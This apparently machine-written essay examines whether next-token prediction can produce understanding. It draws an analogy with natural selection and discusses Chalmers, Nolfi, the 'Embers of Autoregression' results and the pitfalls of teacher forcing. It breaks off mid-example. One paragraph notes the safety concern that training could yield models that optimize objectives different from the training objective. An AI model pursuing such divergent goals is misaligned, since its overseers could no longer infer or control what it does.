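# Evolution's simple fitness objective as an analogy for what next-token prediction can produce

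## Natural selection and next-token training in outline

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the network works through a very large body of text with a single task, next-token prediction, which means assigning probabilities to the next piece of text given the text before it. People disagree about whether a system that learns this way could come to understand anything. Much of the dispute draws on a comparison with biological evolution, a process with an equally simple measure of success that produced animals that perceive, remember and reason.

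The sceptical position, here called the limiting claim, is that a system trained on such a simple target cannot come to understand. The writer Tyler Austin Harper gave a popular version in The Atlantic in June 2025, quoted in Kelsey Piper's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). He wrote that language models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word, and that they "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the models as "stochastic pattern-completion systems" that form no beliefs and no models of the world. The linguist Emily Bender writes in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that chatbots are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". The usual shorthand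 for this position is "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which opposes the view, defines its strong form as the thesis that statistics of which tokens occur together, along with other surface patterns, can ultimately explain everything a model does.

The argument from evolution is that natural selection favoured only reproduction, a target as simple as next-token prediction, and still produced creatures that understand the world. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make this point in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* with a deliberately silly parallel in which humans are "just next-child producers".

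Some sceptics argue from the training data rather than from the simplicity of the target. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to convey. They argue that a system that receives only form gets too little signal to work out that relation. Bender (2026) repeats the point about language models in a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*: "their only input is form". This objection would stand even if the training target were very complicated, as long as the data remained text. The evolution reply therefore doesn't answer it unless someone also shows that text is rich enough to learn from.

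### Fitness and adaptation

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit some of the variation, and that the variation affects how many offspring an individual leaves. When these conditions hold, variants that leave more offspring become more common over the generations, without anyone planning the result. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction produce new variants, whether or not they are useful.

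Belding's ground squirrels live in colonies in the mountain meadows of the western United States. When a coyote or weasel comes near, some of the squirrels give a loud alarm call and their neighbours run for cover. Suppose that squirrels differ in how readily they call, and that part of the difference is genetic. A caller draws the predator's attention to itself, so a quiet squirrel should, other things equal, live longer and leave more young. Calling therefore seems to lower fitness, which is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations, relative to others in its population. This raises the question of why squirrels call.

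Female ground squirrels tend to settle close to their birthplace, so the animals that hear an alarm call are often the caller's sisters and daughters, who carry many of the same genes. Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness, which is 1/2 for full sisters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a readiness to call reduces the caller's expected offspring by 0.1 and gives each of three full sisters nearby an extra 0.1. The sisters' gain counts for 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15, which exceeds the caller's loss of 0.1, so genes for calling spread. A female with no relatives in earshot would lose the same 0.1 with no gain to offset it. Females with close kin nearby do call more readily than females without.

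On this account the alarm call is an adaptation, a trait that exists because earlier versions of it raised fitness, in this case inclusive fitness. The call may also help a naturalist find the colony, but that is not why squirrels have it. "Target" is a figure of speech when applied to evolution. Nobody set fitness as a goal, and a squirrel doesn't need any concept of offspring or relatedness to give the call.

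### Next-token prediction and the loss

A token is a word or a fragment of one. GPT-4, for example, receives "metaphysics" as three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Given any sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

The task is older than neural networks. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon imitated English by opening a random book at a random page, reading until he found the word he had last written, and copying down the word after it. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) reprints the result, which begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Counting longer sequences in a larger library can only help so much, because most sensible sequences of words have never occurred before. When Williamson wrote, a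 Google search found no instance of "tickled an echidna" on the web. A table of counts contains no information about such sequences, so a good predictor must generalise from its training text to new text.

Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are. That number is the loss, and for language models it is the average surprise at the token that came next:

loss = average over all tokens of −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

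The vertical bar means "given". The surprise is −log 1 = 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. For example, if each word in the sentence "Squirrels eat seeds" is one token, a model might assign the following probabilities (the logarithms are natural).

| Earlier tokens | Next token | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
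| (start of text) | Squirrels | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Squirrels | eat | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Squirrels eat | seeds | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The surprises add up to 6.91, and the loss on the sentence is a third of that, 2.30. A model choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step would have the same loss. If the model had given "seeds" a probability of only 0.01, with most of the probability on another token, the loss would have risen to 3.61. Even a perfect predictor would not reach zero loss over a large body of text, because writers often could have continued in several ways. Williamson explains that the loss of a model that matched the true distribution exactly would equal the entropy of the text, the standard measure of that remaining uncertainty.

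Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are little better than chance. The training program runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss, and uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. Because the network uses the same weights for every sentence, a step that makes "seeds" more likely after "Squirrels eat" also shifts other predictions. Over a long run, the changes that help across much of the text accumulate.

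Williamson reports a demonstration in which a tiny network trains on Shakespeare and then continues the words "To be or not". After 200 steps the output is nearly random letters. After 1,000 steps it has English-looking words, in lines like "The profent of little, our actory", and a speaker's name in capitals. By step 2,400 it roughly passes for Shakespeare. Nobody tells the network what a word or a speaker is. Training scores only the predictions and does not specify how the network should make them, so a network may lower its loss by representing whatever hidden facts made one continuation more likely than another.

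### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction over a large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Piper, writing in The Argument, installed OpenAI's GPT-2, an old base model, and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire.

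Post-training is later training on chosen examples, human ratings or checkable rewards. Instruction tuning uses examples that pair requests with good responses. Millière and Buckner describe reinforcement learning from human feedback in three stages. First, people rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model to give responses numerical scores that predict those rankings. Finally, the language model generates responses, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, the check can replace the human ratings.

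*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) argues that post-training changes the core of a model, not just how politely it responds, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin acknowledges that a chatbot still works by returning probabilities for the next token after post-training. "Next-token predictor" is thus a fair description of the form of its output, but it describes what the system was trained to do only during pretraining.

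It is less clear how much of a chatbot's ability comes from each stage. Piper credits almost all of the intelligent behaviour to work done after the base model exists. Her demonstration is not strong enough evidence for that claim, because GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, as she admits, and comparing it with a current chatbot mixes the effect of size with the effect of post-training. A reader commenting on The Argument's article argues instead that almost all the information is in the base model and that fine-tuning merely shifts the predictions. Hussain and colleagues noted in 2025 that pretraining still took the vast majority of data and computing power. This gives the reader's view some support, though a stage's share of computing power is a poor guide to how much ability it supplies.

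The models in use in 2026 have been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and many also run with search engines and other tools, so their abilities are weak evidence about what pretraining alone produces. Sceptics therefore cannot dismiss a current chatbot as having only learned to predict text. It would also be a mistake for defenders of the evolution reply to credit the chatbot's best work to prediction alone. Later sections treat pretraining and reinforcement learning separately.

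### Internal states

Arguments about understanding often depend on what happens inside the network. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it. If a squirrel keeps running after it sees a hawk pass behind a tree, some state of its brain presumably stands in for the hawk.

To look for representations in a network, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from the network's internal activity. They might record the activity on thousands of sentences, label each sentence's subject as singular or plural, train the probe on most of the sentences and test it on the rest. Bender and Koller themselves cite such studies, which by 2020 had found information about subject-verb agreement and other aspects of grammar in language models. A successful probe shows that the network contains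 the information, but not that the network uses it, which the definition of a representation also requires.

A world model, which is more demanding still, is a set of representations that are structured like the domain they concern and used to infer what follows in it. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) illustrates this with a person who meets a tiger. Knowing that tigers pounce, and being able to work out from that where this one will land, helps the person predict what they will see and hear next.

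### Which part corresponds to which

The evolution reply pairs fitness with the loss and natural selection with gradient descent. Alexander, who makes the reply himself, concedes in the Astral Codex Ten post that this pairing is slightly off. Evolution is an outer loop, a slow process that shapes a learner, and the brain's own learning is the faster inner loop. He matches the outer loop with the companies that design AI systems for profit and the inner loop with next-token training. The second match depends on predictive coding, which he accepts. This is the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input.

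*The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) argues that "learning" is the wrong word for the training of language models, which is better seen as evolution at computational speed in an environment of pure text. It attributes much of the disagreement between linguists and enthusiasts for these models to a failure to distinguish learning, maturation and evolution. If this is right, the closest thing to learning within a lifetime is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples or instructions in its input without any change to its weights.

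| Part | Natural selection | Next-token training | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fitness | Low loss | Yes: Astral Codex Ten pairs fitness with company profit |
| Environment | Habitat, including predators, rivals and kin | The training text | In part: Hussain and colleagues allow that the ancestral habitat was potentially richer |
| What changes | How common each gene is in a population | The weights of one network | Yes: weights may be closer to the connections in a single brain |
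| How it changes | Some variants leave more offspring than others | Gradient descent | Yes: evolution for van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, learning for Astral Codex Ten |
| Product | Animals with adaptations, some of which learn | A network that predicts text and adapts to its input | Not as a pairing, though whether the network understands is the point at issue |

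## The case that a simple objective does not limit what is learned

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) objects to inferring limits on what a language model can do from how it was trained. Training reduces the model's errors in matching strings of text, but the trained model's internal processing need not be string matching. He argues that matching strings well may require "all kinds of other processes", quite possibly including world models.

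Chalmers supports this with evolution. The best way for organisms to maximize fitness turned out to involve seeing, flying and having world models. The complaint that "all these systems are doing is maximizing fitness" would correctly describe what selection favoured in animals, but it would leave out these abilities. His example for language models is text about the New York City subway, where a good model of the subway would help a lot with prediction. Suppose a sentence names two stations and the next words are the place to change trains. The subway has more than 400 stations, which makes about 80,000 pairs, and a network that had only stored sentences could not answer for pairs missing from its training text. A network with something like a map could work out the answer. Training on such sentences therefore favours a map, even though the objective is only to predict the next word.

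Hussain and colleagues joke that humans are "just next-child producers" only to counter the assumption that "simple base objectives necessarily produce simple systems". A base objective is whatever the process that shapes a system scores. An instrumental objective is one that the system acquires because it helps with the base objective, as finding food helps with reproduction. Hussain and colleagues accept that competition for resources, among other things, may have made evolution better than text prediction at producing instrumental objectives that favour cognition. But they argue that people had reasons for writing most of the training text, so a model that captured those reasons would predict the text better. They also point out that several prominent theories of the human brain give it a simple predictive objective. If one of those theories is right, anyone who thinks prediction is too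 simple for cognition would have to doubt human cognition too.

They offer no positive argument for or against cognition in language models and do not commit to a definition of it. They also exempt Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning from their criticism, because Bender and Koller explain what the models supposedly lack and why.

### Skills that nobody rewarded

Chalmers describes a possibility, but Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, describes a pattern that occurs in several kinds of system. In what he calls indirect acquisition, a process rewards one ability, and others develop because they contribute to it. He says walking, flying and escaping predators all arose as side effects of molecules copying themselves. When experimenters selected groups of robots for foraging, the robots also developed a way of communicating. A robotic hand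 trained to solve a Rubik's cube learned to turn and shift objects between its fingers. The robot examples show that indirect acquisition isn't peculiar to life on Earth, since it also occurs when people choose the target, both in artificial selection and in the training of a single learner.

Nolfi thinks the same happens in language models. Suppose a story mentions a chest that contains only a key, and in the next sentence "you" pick up the key. The story can continue with unlocking a door but not with taking an apple out of the chest. No sentence states that the chest is now empty, so a good predictor has to keep track of what is in it. Dialogue is harder to predict, because what a character says next depends on what she wants and which events she knows about, and she may not know everything the reader does. Nolfi thinks a system would have to work out her state of mind to predict her words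 accurately.

He adds that skills learned this way tend to fit together, since each helps prediction only to the extent that it works with the others. For instance, a model can answer ordinary questions about geography because it learned its facts and its grammar through the same task.

Nolfi calls evolution's mechanism qualitatively different from the way language models learn. Evolution also works on populations, at several levels of organization and over far longer periods. He accepts that a skill is less likely to develop the more indirectly it is connected to the rewarded task. By that rule, it is surprising that word prediction produces complex cognitive skills, and he explains them by special features of text and of the training signal rather than by the parallel with evolution. His cases show that skills can develop indirectly, but not how often they fail to.

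### Executing adaptations

Evolutionary psychology gives a further reason to distinguish what a process selects for from what it produces. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, hold that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Animals inherit traits that worked for their ancestors and use them wherever they are, because selection cannot adjust their behaviour to each situation. If human taste buds maximized fitness, a person eating too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, which doesn't happen.

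For the same reason, the number of children someone has reveals little about their adaptations. A childless person's eyes are still adaptations for seeing. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its design.

Scott Alexander applies the idea to thinking in his Astral Codex Ten post. A monk who swears an oath of celibacy is using a brain that selection shaped for reproduction, but far outside the conditions that shaped it. Alexander also gives the example of someone doing arithmetic. They don't think about how to reproduce, or reason that they need the right answer to get good grades, a good job, and the money to survive and reproduce. They carry the one and apply the usual order of operations. Reproduction explains why people have brains that can learn arithmetic, but it isn't part of the calculation.

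Alexander argues that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" confuses these levels. Prediction explains how the network got its internal workings, but those workings may not be about tokens, just as a person's arithmetic is not about sex. His more exact version of the analogy replaces evolution with the brain's own predictive learning. A child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He admits this is oversimplified and keeps the evolutionary version mainly because it is easier to teach. He defers the sceptics' arguments from hallucination and from the difference between tokens and sensory data.

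The examples of the monk and the taste buds show that a product of selection can do something other than pursue the target, but not that it will develop understanding. Taste buds, the standard example of an adaptation at work, work without any understanding of nutrition. They are a rule of thumb that served well enough while calories were scarce. A network could likewise contain a large collection of rules of thumb for continuing text, without any thought of "the next token" or any understanding.

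Researchers concerned with AI safety use the same fact about humans to make a more worrying point. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that next-word prediction could produce models that carry out an optimization of their own, for example by planning. Such a model's objective isn't guaranteed to match the one used in training, because the two have to agree only on the training data. The textbook's example is people, whom evolution "optimized" for offspring but who act for pleasure, love and curiosity. If the training objective doesn't limit what a system learns, we also can't reliably infer from that objective what the system has learned.

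### Play-Doh, WD-40 and the function of a language model

According to the arguments so far, little follows from the label "next-token predictor", even if it is accurate. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) dispute the label itself in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They begin by asking why a reductionist should stop at tokens. At a lower level a language model performs linear algebra, so one could call it "just a number cruncher", yet hardly anyone does. Their explanation is that developers adjusted the numbers to predict words better, and on one influential account a thing's function is what somebody designed it to do or what selection favoured it for. Predicting words is therefore the model's function, and the arithmetic is how it performs it.

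Functions can change, though. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and turned it into a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people now use it as a lubricant, but the basic product seems to have stayed much the same. Grzankowski and his co-authors conclude that it is still a water displacer which people happen to use for something else. A new function requires both a new use and redevelopment for that use. Chatbots meet both conditions, since developers tune them with examples and human feedback to answer questions and give advice. Like Play-Doh, they have gained a new function, and "just a next-token predictor" is out of date as a description of what they are for.

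This is a good argument about chatbots, but it depends entirely on post-training. A base model is like WD-40 in that it keeps its original function, which is to predict. The argument from changed function therefore does not answer someone who says that prediction training by itself cannot produce understanding. The WD-40 example does show that a thing's function does not limit what it can do, since WD-40 frees a stuck hinge whatever its official function is. Lin makes a related point about whole systems. Once developers connect a model to tools, its predicted tokens can serve as actions, and the results come back to it as further input. The whole system can then do more, even though the predictor has not changed.

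The second argument is that next-token prediction cannot explain why models differ in what they can do. A model trained to answer questions about baseball can list who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is no help with whisking an egg, unlike a model trained to give baking advice. Both models predict the next token, so explaining the difference requires describing what each has learned about how words, sentences and topics relate to one another.

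Grzankowski and colleagues compare reducing language models to token prediction with the gene's-eye view in biology, which holds that selection acts only on genes. George Williams set out this view in 1966, and Richard Dawkins made it popular. Critics answered that genes must work together in a genome, and that some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this harms the genome as a whole. To understand such a conflict, a biologist has to look at selection on both the element and the genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, such as genes, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, whose success in dealing with the world decides which replicators spread. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly treat token prediction as the way a model assembles its text piece by piece, and place the organization of the finished sentences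 and paragraphs at a higher level. They describe language models as "next token predictors and token network mapping devices".

Simple selection and simple reinforcement learning can also follow the same equation, with the learner's weights in place of population shares. Suppose half of a population responds to some situation with A and half with B, and A-responders leave three times as many offspring as B-responders. The share of A rises from 1/2 to 3/4 in the next generation and to 9/10 in the one after that. Now suppose a single learner chooses between A and B at random, in proportion to weights that start equal, and after every round triples A's weight and leaves B's unchanged. Its probability of choosing A also goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 9/10. Pretraining fits this equation only loosely, because the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next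 instead of rewarding a response the model tried.

"Next-token prediction" is a poor explanation of particular abilities, and this point doesn't depend on the mathematics above or on how closely tokens resemble genes. The paper expressly sets aside the question of whether any of those abilities amounts to grasping meaning, and says only that models have "possibly" learned semantic structure.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets two tests for using a model's training history to dismiss the suggestion that it reasons. The two explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the training history must be the better explanation. Often they do not compete. Next-token prediction on broad data is a very general description that covers many particular tasks, including completing "2 + 2 =" and finishing a syllogism about Socrates.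 A model may have learned to predict such text by learning to reason, in which case both explanations are true. The training history is also a poor explanation, because it fits any output and so predicts none in particular. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model can work out other people's beliefs predicts success on other tasks that require the same ability.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues make an exception for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Training text contains many descriptions of them, which plausibly explains in full why a model can produce such descriptions, without supposing that it feels anything. They ascribe to models only states such as beliefs and desires, in an undemanding sense, and they treat people's readiness to ascribe these states as evidence for them, though further findings could overturn it.

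### Three versions of the argument

These writers share an analogy but draw conclusions of very different strength from it. The weak version is the easiest to defend:

1. Natural selection favoured only fitness.
2. Natural selection produced humans, who understand many things.
3. So a process with a simple target can produce something that understands.
4. So the simplicity of next-token prediction does not, by itself, show that language models cannot understand.

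If the argument that next-token prediction cannot produce understanding rests only on the simplicity of the objective, it depends on the premise that nothing shaped by such a simple objective can understand. Humans are a counterexample. Evolution took billions of years and animals have bodies, but these differences don't save the premise, because it concerns only the simplicity of the objective. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of ruling out a capacity because a system's operations are merely next-token predictions or linear algebra.

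A sceptic might answer that fitness was never simple, because its definition is short but what it takes to reproduce depends on predators, rivals, weather and mates. This is true, and it also applies to prediction, since what it takes to continue a text depends on whether the text is a proof, a recipe or a quarrel. Both objectives are simple to define, but neither is simple if judged by what success requires, and on that measure the objection that prediction is too simple no longer applies. The sceptic would do better to drop the premise that simple objectives always limit what is learned, and look for a problem specific to text prediction.

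The middle version says that prediction training could produce understanding. "Could" has to mean more than that the idea involves no contradiction, or the conclusion would hardly be worth having. It has to mean that this is a live possibility for networks of the kind people build, and that takes more premises:

1. Understanding evolved because it helped organisms to reproduce and because selection was able to reach it by small steps.
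2. Understanding what a text is about would help a network to predict the text.
3. Networks can hold the internal states that understanding requires, and training can reach them.
4. Nothing that evolution had and prediction training lacks is necessary for understanding.
5. So prediction training could produce understanding.

The subway and the chest support the second premise, as does an example in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). The paper describes an investor who cares only about profit but still needs beliefs about firms to make money. A network might similarly track what is true in order to predict text. The paper places this argument in a tradition that includes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who remarked that animals whose inductions always fail usually die too early to leave offspring, a tendency he called "pathetic but praiseworthy".

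But the same paper also reports evolutionary models in which selection doesn't favour accurate beliefs. In some strategic situations, organisms do better if they misperceive the payoffs. In others, selection doesn't favour learning about the environment and acting on the result, so there is no pressure to form beliefs at all. The paper therefore concludes that whether prediction puts a network under pressure to have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

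The analogy depends most on the fourth premise, which a single counterexample does not help establish. If understanding requires a body, an environment richer than text, or something that selection can do and gradient descent cannot, then the human case and the network's case differ in the respect that matters. Each difference that Nolfi and Hussain and colleagues concede is a possible objection to this premise, but the existence of a difference is not decisive. Flight evolved in animals with muscles, for example, but aeroplanes fly without them. A critic also has to show that understanding requires the ingredient the network lacks.

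In the strong version, "could" becomes "will":

1. Good enough prediction of broad enough text requires a model of the things the text is about.
2. Training does reach prediction that good, in networks able to hold such a model.
3. A system that has such a model and uses it understands.
4. So good enough prediction training will produce understanding.

Chalmers comes close to the first premise when he writes that "good enough optimization of prediction error", over a broad enough range of possible models, "ought to lead to robust world-models". He presents this as plausible but not proved. He calls it an empirical question whether the language models of 2023 already had such world-models, and sees some evidence that they did. He also puts the chance that those systems were conscious below 10 percent, so he is not using evolution to argue that optimization must produce every kind of mind.

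Evolution gives little support to the strong version of the claim, that next-token prediction must lead to understanding. Selection favoured fitness in bacteria and ferns as much as in humans, and for just as long, yet bacteria and ferns reproduce very successfully without understanding anything. By this analogy, understanding is one rare way of doing well on a simple objective. Anyone who holds the strong version needs reasons specific to prediction.

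*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that training a network to predict one token at a time can also make its longer passages harder to tell apart from the original source. The paper considers a distinguisher, a test that examines a run of tokens and tries to tell whether the model or the source produced it. For recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and carry an internal state forward, the paper proves that minimizing next-token loss is enough to reduce a distinguisher's advantage, even though nobody trains against the distinguisher or knows what it is. The theorem does not establish what happens inside the network that produces the text.

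The usefulness of a capacity also doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. In a standard machine learning example, an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand can do perfectly well in training by learning the background, but it then labels a cow on a beach as a camel. Language models run a similar risk. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites earlier studies in which next-token training led networks to undesirable shortcuts, which training on several future tokens at once helped to reduce. If a shortcut works on nearly all the training text, little error remains to push the network towards a better method. The strong version's second premise thus depends on how consistently shortcuts cause prediction errors on the training text.

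Some people who would grant the other two premises reject the third. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's internal states are correct insofar as they capture the training data, whereas beliefs are correct insofar as they are true. On that view, even a full world model inside the network would contain no beliefs. The investor example suggests a reply, since her beliefs serve profit and are still true or false. But the cases differ, because everyone agrees that her beliefs are about firms, while people dispute whether the network's map represents the subway or only what people write about it.

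## The case that the objective leaves its mark on what is learned

A simple objective may let a network learn a great deal and still affect which things it learns well. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" that a language model predicts next tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the paper as stating the view they oppose. Shanahan also finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems", so he isn't belittling the models. His point doesn't imply a limit on what a model can do, but it does suggest looking at the training task to predict where a model will go wrong.

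*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a research method. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) The approach comes from biology and cognitive science. One of the paper's examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and retrieves them months later. This suggests it should have a good spatial memory, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on stored seeds.

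Following the psychologist John Anderson, McCoy and his co-authors describe the problem a system has to solve in terms of its goal, environment and computational limitations. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, Internet text and the workings of a neural network. From this they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood doesn't affect which answer is right. They also expected models to do better on tasks that are common on the Internet than on rare tasks of equal difficulty.

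### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and people use this version, called rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. Shifting each letter back decodes the message. This works equally well whether or not the message makes sense, so a person who can decode one message should be able to decode any other.

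A language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input. Bayes' rule splits this probability into two factors (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the code. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A network's estimates are imperfect, so the second factor can change its answer. One of the test messages decodes to a sentence in which people's names "were chanted for security reasons". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's estimate of the first factor favours "chanted" over "changed" by 9 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The combined odds are 9 to 50, so the model writes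 "changed", which is the mistake GPT-4 made.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least likely set, they shuffled all but the first and last words of the altered sentences: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, reports tests of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on 11 tasks. GPT-4's accuracy on four of them was as follows.

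| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |

GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text, but fewer than 3% of those with any other shift. With a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be". It sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse alphabetical order. With numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which web pages mention about equally often, so sorting backwards was not what made the reversed word lists hard.

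McCoy and his co-authors claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them. They used the simplest prompts, knowing that asking a model to work step by step would raise its scores. They also acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences, and any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. The experiments therefore show the influence of the training text at least as clearly as the influence of the next-token objective.

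### Reasoning models and old ciphers

The models in those experiments are now several generations old. The researchers soon repeated part of the work on o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 decoded 92% of rot-13 messages when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but its gap between likely and unlikely answers was larger, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

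With o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens on the second task. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing only words that begin with "i", o1 again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Training for reasoning had made the influence of next-token prediction weaker and harder to see, but had not removed it.

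*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model, on shift ciphers. R1 decoded its message correctly, but its long written reasoning kept questioning the answer because the output "does not make sense in English". On an encoding task with a shift of 3, its intermediate steps were right but its final answer was wrong. These were single examples, and the test didn't compare likely with unlikely answers, so it can't show whether the gap had narrowed. R1's doubts about a correct answer are consistent with a preference for likely text.

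By late 2026, ciphers no longer looked like a weakness. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter had gone unread for more than 200 years, and decoding it took six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

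GPT-6 Astra and the other models involved had post-training, so their success doesn't show what prediction alone can teach. It does show that GPT-4's 13% isn't a ceiling for language models. The task also differs from McCoy's experiment because a codebreaker expects the hidden message to make sense. A preference for likely sentences helps with a general's letter, but it hurts with a shuffled list of words. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data to help AI with them, a difficulty that human codebreakers share.

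### Compounding errors and missing plans

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, try to trace a failure to the training objective. They first separate two complaints that critics often treat as one.

One complaint about next-token prediction is that a model generating text adds each token it writes to its input, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has only a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of being entirely right. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but point out that it assumes a model that is right 99% of the time when the text so far is correct. Such a model may have learned a good plan but failed to carry it out. A program that checks each step and goes back after an error might still recover the right answer.

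Nor does writing one token at a time rule out planning. The probability of any sequence equals a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, r₃) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂)

The same holds for longer sequences, so an accurate enough next-token predictor could reproduce any source of text, including one that plans.

The second complaint, which Bachmann and Nagarajan think is more serious, is that training may fail to produce an accurate predictor. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When an answer requires a plan, the correct earlier tokens can make the later ones easy to predict without planning, and training then does little to teach the model to plan.

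Their test is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. Here is a small one with two arms:

- 7 → 3 → 12 → 5
- 7 → 9 → 4 → 8

The network receives the six arrows in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (5), and has to write "7, 3, 12, 5". The easy method is to work backwards. The arrow into 5 comes from 12, the arrow into 12 comes from 3, and 3 is next to the start. Under teacher forcing, however, the network makes three separate predictions after the 7.

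| Correct tokens supplied | Token to predict | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 7, 3 | 12 | Find the arrow that starts at 3 |
| 7, 3, 12 | 5 | Find the arrow that starts at 12, or copy the goal |

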